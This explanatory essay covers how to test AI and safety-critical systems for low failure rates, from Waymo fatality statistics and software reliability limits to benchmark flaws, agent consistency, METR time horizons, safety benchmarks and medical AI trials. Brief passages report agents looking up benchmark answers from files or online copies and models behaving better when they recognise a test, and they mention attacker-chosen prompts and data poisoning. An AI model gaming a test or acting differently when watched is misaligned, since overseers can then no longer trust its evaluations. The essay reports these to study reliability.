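Those distances assume that nothing goes wrong. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far the cars would have to drive for a test at 95% confidence to have an 80% chance of detecting a death rate 20% below the human one. Their formula is *n* = *λ* × ((1.645 + 0.842)/(*H* − *λ*))², where *H* is the human death rate per mile, *λ* is the driverless cars' rate, 1.645 corresponds to the 95% confidence and 0.842 to the 80% chance of detection. This comes to about 11 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 500 years, and about 100 people would die during the test. Smaller improvements take far more driving to confirm because the difference *H* − *λ* is squared in the denominator. For cars that are only 5% safer, the distance is 215 billion miles.

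*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises estimates like this from RAND, Mobileye and Volvo because they rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. With 100 deaths, the approximation is accurate enough for the 11 billion mile estimate, but it fails for a much safer car. If driverless cars had 80% fewer deaths, it would give 177 million miles, which can't be right because even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million. The Poisson distribution gives about 580 million miles, with no more than two deaths.

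By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver, just short of the 275 million in the calculation. At the 2013 rate, we would expect about three deaths over that distance. With no deaths, Waymo would have come very close to passing the test.

The Los Angeles Times describes three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars. In San Francisco, a collision involving an empty Waymo and at least five other vehicles killed one person and an animal. In Arizona, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo, was thrown into the road and died. The third crash killed a pedestrian in Dallas in August, so both its date and its location fall outside these miles. Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of the three.

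Two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles is a rate of 0.74 per 100 million, about a third below the 2013 figure for deaths. But the upper 95% confidence bound is 2.3 per 100 million, more than twice the 2013 figure. If the taxis were as deadly as the average human driver, they would have two or fewer fatal crashes over this distance 43% of the time. The count is compatible with taxis being anywhere from much safer than human drivers to somewhat more dangerous. If their true rate is a third lower, Waymo would need to drive about 3.7 billion miles to have a good chance of showing the difference.

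Both crashes should count, even though Waymo did not appear to cause them, because the human figure includes all deaths, whoever was to blame. Leaving them out would reduce the count to zero and the bound to 1.1 per 100 million miles, which almost matches the human figure. But a fair comparison would then also have to exclude deaths in which a human driver was blameless, which would lower the human rate and increase the distance needed. Counting only crashes the taxi caused would also ignore its ability to avoid some crashes that other people start. Counting all crashes on both sides is therefore better, even though no driver could have prevented some of them.

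The result also depends on which human rate we choose:

| Human rate per 100 million miles | Number expected in 271.3 million miles | Chance of two or fewer at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (illustration) | 1.4 | 84% |
| 1.09 (US deaths, 2013) | 3.0 | 43% |
| 1.73 (US deaths, 1994) | 4.7 | 15% |
| 2.50 (illustration) | 6.8 | 3% |

Two crashes would be good evidence that the taxis are safer only in the last row. Kalra and Paddock's rate includes motorcyclists, who die about 20 times as often per mile as road users overall, so leaving them out lowers it. Leaving out freeways probably raises it, because they tend to have fewer deaths per mile than other roads. Counting vehicles instead of deaths, as Waymo does for its crashes, would also raise it, because one death can involve several vehicles. Waymo advises against using a national average because crash rates vary widely between places.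 It has published rates of fatal crashes for human drivers and plans to use them once its taxis have driven far enough. Its results for serious injuries are much stronger because people have far more serious crashes than fatal ones.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not drive far enough to determine the cars' fatality rate before putting them on sale. That conclusion has held up. Waymo now drives millions of miles a week and could reach 580 million within a few years, but it will drive most of those miles with paying passengers, so most of the evidence will come after the cars are in commercial use.

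### Why testing alone cannot reach very low rates

Engineers have looked for quicker ways to test aircraft software since the 1970s. In a 1993 paper for NASA, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli examined the main proposals and argued that none works for failure rates below about one in ten million hours.

In ordinary testing, a single copy of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight would run for an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the expected wait to 114 years, but one failure would still be far too few for a reliable estimate of the failure rate.

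The next proposal was to test a program until it fails, fix the fault, repeat the process, and extrapolate from how the failure rate falls with each repair. Butler and Finelli took figures from an experiment in which one program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on fewer than 0.1% after the sixth. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these rates and extended it to predict that the program would reach the target after 23 repairs. But each remaining fault causes failures less often than the last, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing. For the other five programs, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

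They also considered having three teams write separate versions of a program and using the majority result. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will fail together in only about three runs in a trillion. For a program that runs once a second, that is about one system failure in 100 million hours. Without independence, the chance of a failure in any given hour could be anything from zero to about 1%. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program failed together much more often than independence would predict, just as fog can make a car's camera and lidar fail together. Showing that joint failures are rare enough again requires thousands of years of testing.

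Butler and Finelli found one exception, which is that a system that receives few inputs can be tested much faster than it runs in service. If a system makes one decision a day and a computer can test each decision in a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure drops from over a million years to 16 months. They set this exception aside because aircraft controls handle at least ten inputs a second. It applies better to language models, since a developer can run millions of stored questions through many copies of a model at once. But they also pointed out that deciding whether an output is correct can take longer than producing it. A computer can mark an arithmetic problem immediately, but a doctor takes two minutes to check advice about chest pain, and this soon limits how fast testing can go. At that speed, checking 30 million answers would take about 500 doctors a full year.

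Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, in which people start with a belief about the failure rate and update it as results come in. If we start by treating every failure rate as equally plausible, then after *t* hours without a failure, the probability of another *s* hours without one is *t*/(*t* + *s*). A system that has run for a year without a failure therefore has only a 50% chance of running for another year without one. To bring the chance of failure in the next hour down to one in a billion, we need about a billion hours of operation without a failure.

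A system may be far safer than these results allow anyone to demonstrate. Strigini (2025) recalls that in the 1980s Littlewood asked how Airbus had turned its one-in-a-billion requirement for computer-controlled flight "into a claimed fact". Strigini also notes that scheduled air travel has been remarkably safe. That long record is now evidence of safety, but it did not exist when Airbus's first computer-controlled aircraft took off.

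The limit also applies only to very low failure rates. Aircraft engineers can't test for a rate of one in a billion, but that is no reason for a hospital to give up on testing if it needs to show a rate of one in 10,000. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can put a number on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Where they can, he thinks merely following a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

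### What the calculation assumes

The rule of three holds only if the trials are independent, the test inputs come from the same mix as those in real use, and the system stays the same.

Testers can break the first assumption without noticing. Suppose they write 1,000 questions and reword each one 30 times to reach 30,000. If the model always gets either all 30 versions of a question right or all 30 wrong, the test contains only 1,000 independent trials. The bound is then three in 1,000, which is 30 times higher than 30,000 independent trials would give.

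A new model version most obviously breaks the third condition. Suppose a hospital uses a system for 1,000 doses a day and rechecks every dose. Collecting 30,000 results takes 30 days. If the supplier updates the model every month, the hospital will finish testing each version just as it is replaced. The hospital could run the stored cases through the new version in an afternoon, but if the developer has trained the model to get those cases right, they no longer represent the cases it will handle in use.

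Suppose the model stays the same, but the hospital starts using it on a children's ward. Children receive 5% of all doses, and the system gets one in 100 of theirs wrong. That adds five errors per 10,000 doses overall, five times the limit, even though the earlier test was sound for adults. The National Academies committee notes that machine learning has traditionally assumed a fixed mix of inputs, and that its methods fail when the mix changes, as it inevitably does in practice. A sudden change can also make errors less independent. At the start of an epidemic, thousands of people may ask a chatbot about the same new symptom in one week, and a single mistake will affect them all.

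The calculation fails most badly when an attacker chooses the inputs. Suppose one wording in a million gets a model to give dangerous instructions. A test of 30,000 randomly chosen wordings has a 97% chance of missing it, and the average failure rate of one in a million is well within the limit. But once an attacker has found the wording, it works every time, and he can share it with others. If he can also alter the documents the model reads or the data it learns from, the system in use is no longer the one that was tested. A failure rate from random testing is therefore almost useless for predicting deliberate misuse, and testers need to search for weaknesses as an attacker would. A related problem arises when a model behaves better because it recognises a test, since the test inputs then differ from real ones in a way that affects its behaviour.

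### Adding evidence from elsewhere

Since no one can run three billion hours of tests, engineers have to combine testing with other evidence. A Bayesian calculation is the most direct way to do this. A simple version treats the prior evidence as *a* extra trials without a failure. If the new test adds *n* more, there is a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 3/(*a* + *n*).

Suppose the hospital can check only 10,000 doses from an updated model. The previous version made no errors in 30,000 doses, and specialists judge the two versions similar enough to count two-thirds of those results. That adds 20,000 trials to the new 10,000, so if the new checks also find no errors, the hospital can claim an error rate of at most one in 10,000. The two-thirds figure is the weak point, because if the update changed how the model handles kidney function, the old results may not count at all for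 patients whose dose depends on it.

A claim of a very low failure rate rests almost entirely on the prior. A manufacturer that wants to claim one failure in a billion hours after 10,000 hours of testing needs a prior equivalent to another 2,999,990,000 hours of testing. The claim is therefore credible only if there are good reasons for that prior.

Simulation can supply far more trials than road tests. Waymo recreated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about deaths because no one has to wait for new ones. But a test built from human crashes can only show whether the software avoids human mistakes, since it includes no crashes that only a driverless car would have, such as one caused by misreading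 a reflection.

Simulation also lets engineers test dangerous situations far more often than they occur on the road. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van once in every million miles. If a simulated car meets this situation 1,000 times and never hits the child, the rule of three puts the chance of a collision at no more than three in 1,000 each time. Multiplying the two rates gives at most three such collisions in a billion miles, from 1,000 short simulations. This works only if the engineers know how often the situation occurs, have thought of all the other dangerous situations, and have a simulator in which sensors and people behave as they do on the road. Running more simulated miles makes the estimated failure rate more precise but doesn't correct errors in the simulator.

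Near misses and minor injuries are another source of evidence, because they happen much more often than deaths. In 2013 there were about 70 reported injuries on US roads for every death. If that ratio also held for driverless taxis, Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would imply 82% fewer deaths, or about 0.5 instead of the three we would otherwise expect. The actual count is two fatal crashes. With 0.5 expected, two or more would occur by chance about one time in ten, so the ratio could still be right. But there is good reason to expect it to differ, because Waymo has cut crashes at junctions much more than rear-end crashes, and the two are not equally deadly.

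Near misses are also easy to misuse as a target. A developer who rewards software for braking hard less often may get a smoother ride but also more collisions. Near misses are more reliable as a warning to look for a fault, as when Waymo's taxis kept driving into construction zones.

### Proving part of the system and asking less of the rest

A formal proof needs no trials, but the methods available for learned programs work only on a small scale. The National Academies committee reports that researchers compare the leading methods on sets of small, simple pictures, and that these methods fall orders of magnitude short of the scale of the vision programs now in use. They mostly prove that small changes to individual pixels won't change the program's answer. The changes that fog or snow makes to a picture are much harder to describe mathematically.

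A small conventional program, such as the hospital's rule blocking any dose above a patient's maximum, is far easier to verify. The proof assumes that the limits and records are correct and that every dose goes through the check. People can inspect and test those assumptions much more easily than they can predict everything a language model might do.

The most effective way around the limit is to design the system so that the AI doesn't have to be so reliable. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, accepts that testing cannot show a low enough failure rate for aircraft software and asks whether the software needs to be that reliable. That depends on what happens between a software failure and an injury.

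Suppose a hospital wants no more than one injury in ten million doses. To show this directly, it would need 30 million doses without an injury, which would take 82 years at 1,000 a day. If a pharmacist catches 99 in 100 wrong doses, and one in ten of those she misses injures a patient, the AI needs an error rate of only one in 10,000, because 1/10,000 × 1/100 × 1/10 is one in ten million. The hospital can show that with 30,000 error-free doses, which would take 30 days. It can test the pharmacist by planting 300 realistic errors. If she catches every one, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on her miss rate.

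This approach needs far fewer trials, but as in the hospital's safety case, the AI's own errors must be no harder to catch than the planted ones. Each of the two tests also has up to a 5% chance of giving a bound that is too low, so the hospital can be only 90% confident, rather than 95%, that both are right, even before allowing for doubt about the one-in-ten figure. It could run more trials to make up for the lower confidence.

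A design like this is possible only where something can catch the error in time. When a chatbot advises someone at home with chest pain, there may be nobody to check the answer before the person acts on it, so the model's own failure rate has to be nearly as low as the target.

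## Why success on language tasks does not establish reliability

Developers' published scores are a poor guide to whether a model fails rarely enough for high-stakes use. Most come from benchmarks, which compare models using a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule. *Reliability* is how consistently a system succeeds when people repeat a task, reword it or change the conditions. A model can do very well on a benchmark and still be unreliable, partly because of how researchers build and score these tests.

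### Benchmarks retire before anyone studies the last errors

*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow et al., 2025) describes what usually happens to a benchmark. At first, the best models score below 50%. Scores then rise and level off at around 90 to 95%. Researchers call the benchmark saturated, blame the remaining errors on faulty questions, and move on to a harder test. Developers therefore have little reason to fix those errors, which are the ones that matter most to a hospital.

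To find out whether the questions were to blame, the researchers gave samples from 15 older benchmarks to several models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected errors in the answer key and removed questions that were ambiguous or contradictory. They call the revised sets "platinum" benchmarks, on which a perfect score should be possible.

One of the 15 was SVAMP, a set of school arithmetic problems. Of the 300 questions in the sample, 27 were badly written and three had the wrong answer in the key. The average model made about 19 errors on the original questions and about four on the 273 in the cleaned set. So flaws in the benchmark caused roughly three-quarters of the apparent errors, and the rest were real. A system with the cleaned set's error rate would get about 16 of the hospital's 1,000 daily doses wrong.

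Some of the errors followed a pattern. When asked which of two events happened second, three of the models named the first event more than 85% of the time. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was asked how many six-seat buses a school needed for 4,422 pupils. It correctly divided to get exactly 737, then rounded up to 738. On similar problems where the right answer was a prime number, it made this mistake 20% of the time. An overall score of 95% does not reveal this kind of fault, but someone whose work involves many such questions would encounter it often.

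These models date from January 2025 or earlier, and developers have replaced them several times. Even then, the more capable models made fewer errors, and the best one, OpenAI's o1, made none on the 273 cleaned SVAMP questions. But by the rule of three, a perfect score on a test this small is compatible with a failure rate as high as 1.1%, so it can't support a claim of one error in 10,000.

### One success is not repeated success

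Testers often run an agent once on each task and report the share it completes. Suppose two agents both score 80% on 100 tasks. The first always completes the same 80 tasks and fails the rest, while the second has an 80% chance of completing each task. A single run can't distinguish them, so some testers repeat each task *k* times and count it only if every run succeeds, a measure called pass^k. With five runs, the first agent still scores 80%, while the second scores 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

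A hospital could use the first agent fairly safely once it had identified the 20 tasks and given them to people. It couldn't do this with the second agent, which might fail at any task. Taking the majority result of five runs would raise the second agent's success rate to 94% but wouldn't help the first agent. Voting works only if the hospital can hold back the result until all five runs finish, so it doesn't help when an agent does something irreversible during a run, such as deleting a file.

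In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues ran agents based on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times on each task in two benchmarks. The first, GAIA, has 165 assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and working with files. The second, τ-bench, simulates customer service for an airline. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks because others had found errors in the remaining 24.

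Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports outcome consistency, calculated as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of a task's runs that succeed, and averaged over all tasks. A task scores 1 if every run ends the same way, 0.36 if four runs in five succeed, and 0 if the runs split evenly. The reported averages range from 0.55 to 0.87. If every inconsistent task had just one odd run out of five, an average of 0.85 would mean that the agent was inconsistent on about 23% of tasks. Agents were inconsistent even though the researchers switched off the randomness in the models' choice of words wherever the developer allowed it. Small differences in how servers carry out the calculations can still change a model's output.

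An earlier version of this measure gave zero to any task whose runs didn't all agree, which made the agents look worse than they were. The researchers corrected the mistake after four readers spotted it. Even the corrected score needs to be read alongside accuracy, because an agent can be consistently wrong. The least accurate agent completed 16.7% of tasks but scored 0.80 for consistency.

The researchers conclude that 24 months of rapid progress in accuracy brought only small improvements in reliability. Their overall reliability score, which also covers how well agents cope with changed conditions and predict their own failures, ranges from 0.69 to 0.87, while accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced. But the overall score makes progress look slower because it includes the handling of technical faults, which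 most agents already do almost perfectly, leaving little room to improve. The separate measures, such as consistency, are more informative. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task.

The researchers also found that agents could access GAIA's answers. Some answers were in a file the agent could open, and agents often found copies of the benchmark online. An agent that looks up the answers can be both accurate and consistent, but this doesn't show how well it would do a job where there are no answers to look up. The researchers closed these loopholes before publishing their final results.

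### Small changes in the question

Models can also fail when a problem's wording changes but its logic stays the same. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University studied this with Blocksworld, a planning puzzle in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. GPT-4 solved about a third of the puzzles. When the group kept the rules the same but replaced the names of the actions with unrelated words, so that "pick up" became "attack", GPT-4 solved fewer than one in 20.

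In 2024 the group tested o1-preview, an early model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. It solved about 98% of the ordinary puzzles, 53% of the disguised ones, and about 24% of larger puzzles that needed at least 20 moves. A conventional planning program does equally well on both wordings because it doesn't use the meanings of the words.

These results are now old, and they partly show how quickly models improve. They also show that a score of 98% may apply only to problems of the same size and wording as those in the test. People would probably find the disguised puzzles harder too, so the drop doesn't prove the models couldn't reason. For a safety claim, the drop matters whatever its cause, because users won't word their questions like those in a benchmark.

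More recent models still have a milder form of this problem. In the Princeton study, GPT-4o reworded each task's instructions in five ways, such as changing "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". The agent with the highest overall reliability score completed 74.6% of tasks with the original wording and kept 84% of that accuracy with the new wording, which implies a success rate of about 63%. Yet the same agent lost almost no accuracy when the researchers caused technical faults, such as tools returning errors. Some of the drop after rewording may have occurred because GPT-4o subtly changed the tasks, which would make the agent look less reliable than it was.

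### Scoring that rewards guessing

An answer of "I don't know" can be very useful in a hospital, because a pharmacist can then take over. Most benchmarks give no credit for it. Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each, and a model can answer 70 of them correctly without guessing. It scores 70% if it leaves the rest blank, but guessing raises its expected score to 77.5%, even though it then gives an average of 22.5 wrong answers instead of none.

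Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025) argue that models hallucinate partly because both training and testing reward guessing. They want researchers to change how the main benchmarks are scored instead of adding separate tests for hallucination. This makes sense because developers compete on the main benchmarks and could do badly on a separate test without falling in the rankings. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) names WildBench, a test based on real conversations, as the only benchmark that gives partial credit for uncertainty. Even on WildBench, "I don't know" can score lower than a fair answer with a few made-up details.

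One solution is to deduct points for wrong answers. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three and a blank scores zero, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right. If a wrong answer loses 99 points, the threshold is 99%. The right penalty depends on how much harm a mistake would do, so a test on drug doses should have a much higher penalty than a test on film trivia.

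The Princeton researchers asked agents to rate their confidence after each task, to test how well the agents judged their own work. They found that *calibration*, the match between an agent's stated confidence and its success rate, had improved noticeably in recent models. But an agent that claims 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, even though its ratings can't help anyone decide which tasks to check.

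An agent's confidence ratings can help people find its failures only if it has good *discrimination*, meaning that it is more confident about its successes than its failures. The researchers measure this as the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, so random ratings would score about 0.5. The agents scored between 0.54 and 0.75. One that completed 80% of its tasks scored only 0.54, so its ratings would hardly help anyone find the 20% it failed.

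The better calibration suggests that developers can improve models' confidence estimates even while most benchmarks ignore them. Discrimination has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse. A hospital that planned to send only low-confidence doses to its pharmacist would need to test discrimination on its own doses.

### How errors add up over a long task

If any mistake ruins a 100-step task, an agent that succeeds at 99% of steps will complete the task only 0.99¹⁰⁰ of the time, or about 37%. To complete 99.9% of such tasks, it would have to succeed at 99.999% of steps. Noticing and repairing nine in ten of its mistakes would help as much as making a tenth as many. Either would raise its effective success rate per step to 99.9%, and it would then complete about 90% of the tasks.

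METR's time horizons show how much less reliable AI models become as tasks get longer. METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert at least 16 hours, but 80% of the time only on tasks that take about three hours. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found a similar gap in other models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

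High-stakes uses need success rates far above 80%, and METR said it had too few tasks to measure even 95% with confidence. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model for estimating the horizon at higher success rates. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human. Its success rate then falls with task length the way a radioactive material decays over time, and its 50% horizon is its half-life. The horizon for a success rate *p* is the 50% horizon multiplied by ln(*p*)/ln(0.5).

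Ord's model gives Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of about five hours, not the three that METR estimated. Two other curves that researchers use can match both of METR's figures. One is the log-logistic curve that METR itself fits, and the other is the Weibull curve, which allows the chance of failure per minute to fall as tasks get longer. If we take the 50% horizon to be exactly 16 hours, the three curves give these results:

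| Success rate required | Ord's constant failure rate | Log-logistic curve | Weibull curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 14 seconds | 4 seconds |

The last two rows are extrapolations. The curves agree closely where there are data, but at 99.9% they differ by a factor of about 20. The only safe conclusion is that an agent that can often do two days' work may be dependable only on very short tasks, and that we don't know how short those tasks must be.

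### Which tasks fail

Ord has since changed his mind about the constant failure rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he accepted Gus Hamilton's finding that the Weibull curve fitted better. This might mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task, but the same pattern can also arise because some tasks are harder than others.

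Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the rest. It completes about 73% of one-hour tasks. If its failure rate were the same on every task, it would complete only 8% of eight-hour tasks, but it completes 36% because it still does well on the easier half. The agent seems to become more dependable as it goes on, although its chance of failure never changes within any task.

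*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows mathematically that curves like METR's can't distinguish these explanations, and that repeated runs of the same tasks can help. The paper is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did most of the derivations, which Zhao checked. Zhao cites Drew Nguyen and William Fithian's analysis of METR's data, which found that repeated runs of the same task all ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Zhao's own analysis found no evidence that the risk of failure falls during a task.

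Another study that Zhao cites found that requiring four successes in four runs made the 50% horizon about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. If Ord's original model held and all tasks were equally hard for their length, the horizon would be four times shorter, because an agent would be as likely to fail at least once in four runs of a one-hour task as in a single run of a four-hour task. So an agent's failures are more concentrated in particular tasks than a constant failure rate would suggest.

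This is fairly good news for safety, since people can learn not to give an agent tasks it repeatedly fails. They still need to recognise those tasks before something goes wrong, and the agents' own confidence ratings are not yet good enough for that.

### Why safety benchmarks do not fill the gap

Researchers have also built many benchmarks specifically for safety. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 170 test only for known risks, typically with fixed prompts. Another 33 look for new forms of anticipated risks, and only two look for unforeseen problems. A good result on most of these benchmarks therefore shows that a model resists the dangers their designers thought of.

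In 166 of the benchmarks, the main result is the share of tests a model passes. Only 36 distinguish more serious harm from less serious harm, and 14 of those give a principled reason for how they do it. On a pass-or-fail test, writing an insulting joke can count as much as explaining how to make a poison.

A pass rate also leaves out how often people make each kind of request. In one of the reviewers' examples, Claude 3 Haiku, an old and small model, refused 97.8% of test prompts about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful ones. In a large collection of real conversations, about five requests in 10,000 concerned self-harm and 14 in 10,000 were hateful. At those rates, the model would respond to about 11 self-harm requests and 69 hateful ones in every million requests, roughly a sixfold difference despite similar pass rates.

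This calculation is closer to an estimate of risk, but it depends on real requests being as easy to refuse as the test prompts. It also leaves out the consequences of each response. A dangerous answer about self-harm may do much more damage than a hateful one, and refusing without offering help may also be unsafe if the person urgently needs it.

Many other safety tests are questionnaires that ask a model what it would do or which action is right. In one, the model is babysitting and must choose between exposing the child to something lethal and keeping the child safe. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that the answers are poor evidence of what an agent will do. A questionnaire describes the situation in a few lines and points out the moral choice, but an agent at work has to notice the problem on its own, perhaps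 in one email among dozens of routine messages, and can take many actions that no questionnaire would list.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their case preliminary and say it is an open question whether questionnaire answers predict an agent's behaviour. They accept that such tests may measure how well a model predicts people's ethical judgements. But predicting those judgements is a capability, so a more capable model could score better without behaving more safely.

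Watching what agents do provides better evidence. Anthropic's behavioural audits do this in simulated situations. On τ-bench, the Princeton researchers used a language model to check the full record of each conversation for rule violations, such as changing a booking without permission. The newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations, and serious violations were rare. But the benchmark's 26 tasks are too few to estimate how rare serious violations would be among millions of customers.

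### Whether improvement will be fast enough

The best reason for optimism is that models are also improving quickly on measures that require a high success rate. METR's 2025 paper found that the length of tasks models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every 204 days, almost the same as the 207 days for tasks they could complete 50% of the time. Newer models also break fewer rules and are better calibrated. If these trends continue, developers could eventually reach very low failure rates without solving reliability as a separate problem.

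We can use the three curves to estimate how long this might take. The 50% horizon has recently doubled every four months. If every horizon doubles at that pace, agents would reach a 99.9% success rate on 16-hour tasks three to five years after METR's measurement of Mythos Preview. They could reach 99.99% on a two-minute task, such as judging advice about chest pain, in 15 months to a little over three years. That would meet the hospital's limit of one error in 10,000, which is a reason to take the trend seriously.

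In *New Paper*, a blog post about the Princeton study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say that autonomous agents in high-stakes work need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stops being a concern. They don't think agents based on language models are on track for this. They acknowledge that extending their reliability trend in a straight line would give perfect reliability in about three years, but they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

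Ord's original model similarly implies that cutting failures on a given task to a tenth requires the horizon to double about 3.3 times. That takes roughly 13 months at the current pace of doubling and almost two years at the older one. Optimists and sceptics can therefore agree that each tenfold reduction is equally hard but disagree about how long it takes and whether the trend in software will hold elsewhere.

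There are good reasons to doubt that it will, such as the models' weaker results on METR's tasks that call for judgement. The trend also doesn't directly measure danger, because failing a programming task is not the same as causing harm. A better model may not prevent errors that come from missing information, such as a symptom the patient left out. Failure rates could fall quickly for several years and then level off above what a hospital can accept.

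Researchers could test this by following one use over several generations of models. For drug doses, they might collect 30,000 varied cases from patients' records, keep them secret so developers can't train on them, and have specialists agree on the right doses. They would run every new model several times on each case, varying the wording of the notes, and record how much harm each error could do. If the rate of serious errors fell by a similar proportion with each generation, they could estimate when it would reach one in 10,000. If the rate began to level off, they could study the remaining errors to find out why.

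The answer key would have to be extremely accurate. A model that met the target would make at most about three errors in 30,000 cases, but if the specialists got just 1% of the doses wrong, the key would contain 300 mistakes. The specialists would have to recheck every case where the model disagreed with the key, as Vendrow and colleagues did, and a sample of the cases where it agreed, because the model and the specialists could make the same mistake.

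## Medicine: from examination scores to patients

Medicine is a good field for checking whether AI that scores well on tests also performs well in real use, because language models do very well on medical examinations and researchers have run randomised trials of medical AI. The usual test is MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing examinations, on which about 60% is a pass. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) report in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* that models now get nearly perfect scores on licensing examinations.

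OpenAI released a harder test, HealthBench, in May 2025. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and for each one doctors wrote a list of things a good reply should include or avoid. Another language model marks the replies against these lists. At release, OpenAI's o3 scored 60%, and GPT-4o, an older model used in several of the main medical trials, scored 32%. Later models have scored higher.

An examination question supplies all the relevant facts, usually in medical language, and lists the right answer among the options. Someone using a model at home has to work out which symptoms to mention and then decide whether to act on the reply. HealthBench is closer to home use because it uses conversations, but the model writes only the last reply and nobody acts on it. A model could therefore do well on both tests and still leave patients no better off.

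### Breast screening in Sweden

The best evidence from patients concerns a program that reads mammograms, a much narrower tool than a language model. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each scan. *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, in The ASCO Post, describes the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,915 women to either this method or AI-supported reading between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI-supported group, the program scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan that scored 9 or less, and two read each scan that scored 10, so a person looked at every scan.

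The researchers checked for harm before the trial ended. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, an analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, and the same rate of false alarms in both groups. By the end of the trial, the detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without, and radiologists had 44% less reading to do, as an expert panel noted in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

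Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, so finding more cancers is not necessarily a benefit. The final paper, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), therefore compares rates of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next one is due. These include the cancers that screening missed, so their rate is a much closer measure of harm than the number of cancers found. HealthDay (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

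Those rates imply about 82 interval cancers in one group and 93 in the other. A difference of 11 could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval calculated from these counts runs from about 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to about 19% more. MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the new method was not worse than the old one by more than a preset margin. It succeeded, which supports the claim that AI can take over nearly half of the reading without many more missed cancers, but doesn't show that AI reduces the number missed. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports a 16% fall in invasive interval cancers, but this is based on even fewer cases.

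Screening with AI also had a higher sensitivity, which is the share of cancers that screening found. Sensitivity was 73.8% with ordinary reading, according to epocrates, and 6.7 percentage points higher with AI. Most of the rise comes from about 75 extra cancers found at screening. If all of these would have caused symptoms before the next scan, there should have been about 75 fewer interval cancers, but there were only 11 fewer. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have been found at a later screening, or never. The expert panel thinks finding them was a real benefit, because most were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is plausible, but it would take many more years to find out whether fewer women die.

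### A language model in the public's hands

Bean and colleagues, a team led from Oxford, tested whether language models help ordinary people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right level of care for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website.

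The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and repeated the experiment with a language model playing the patient:

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patient using a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Person using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

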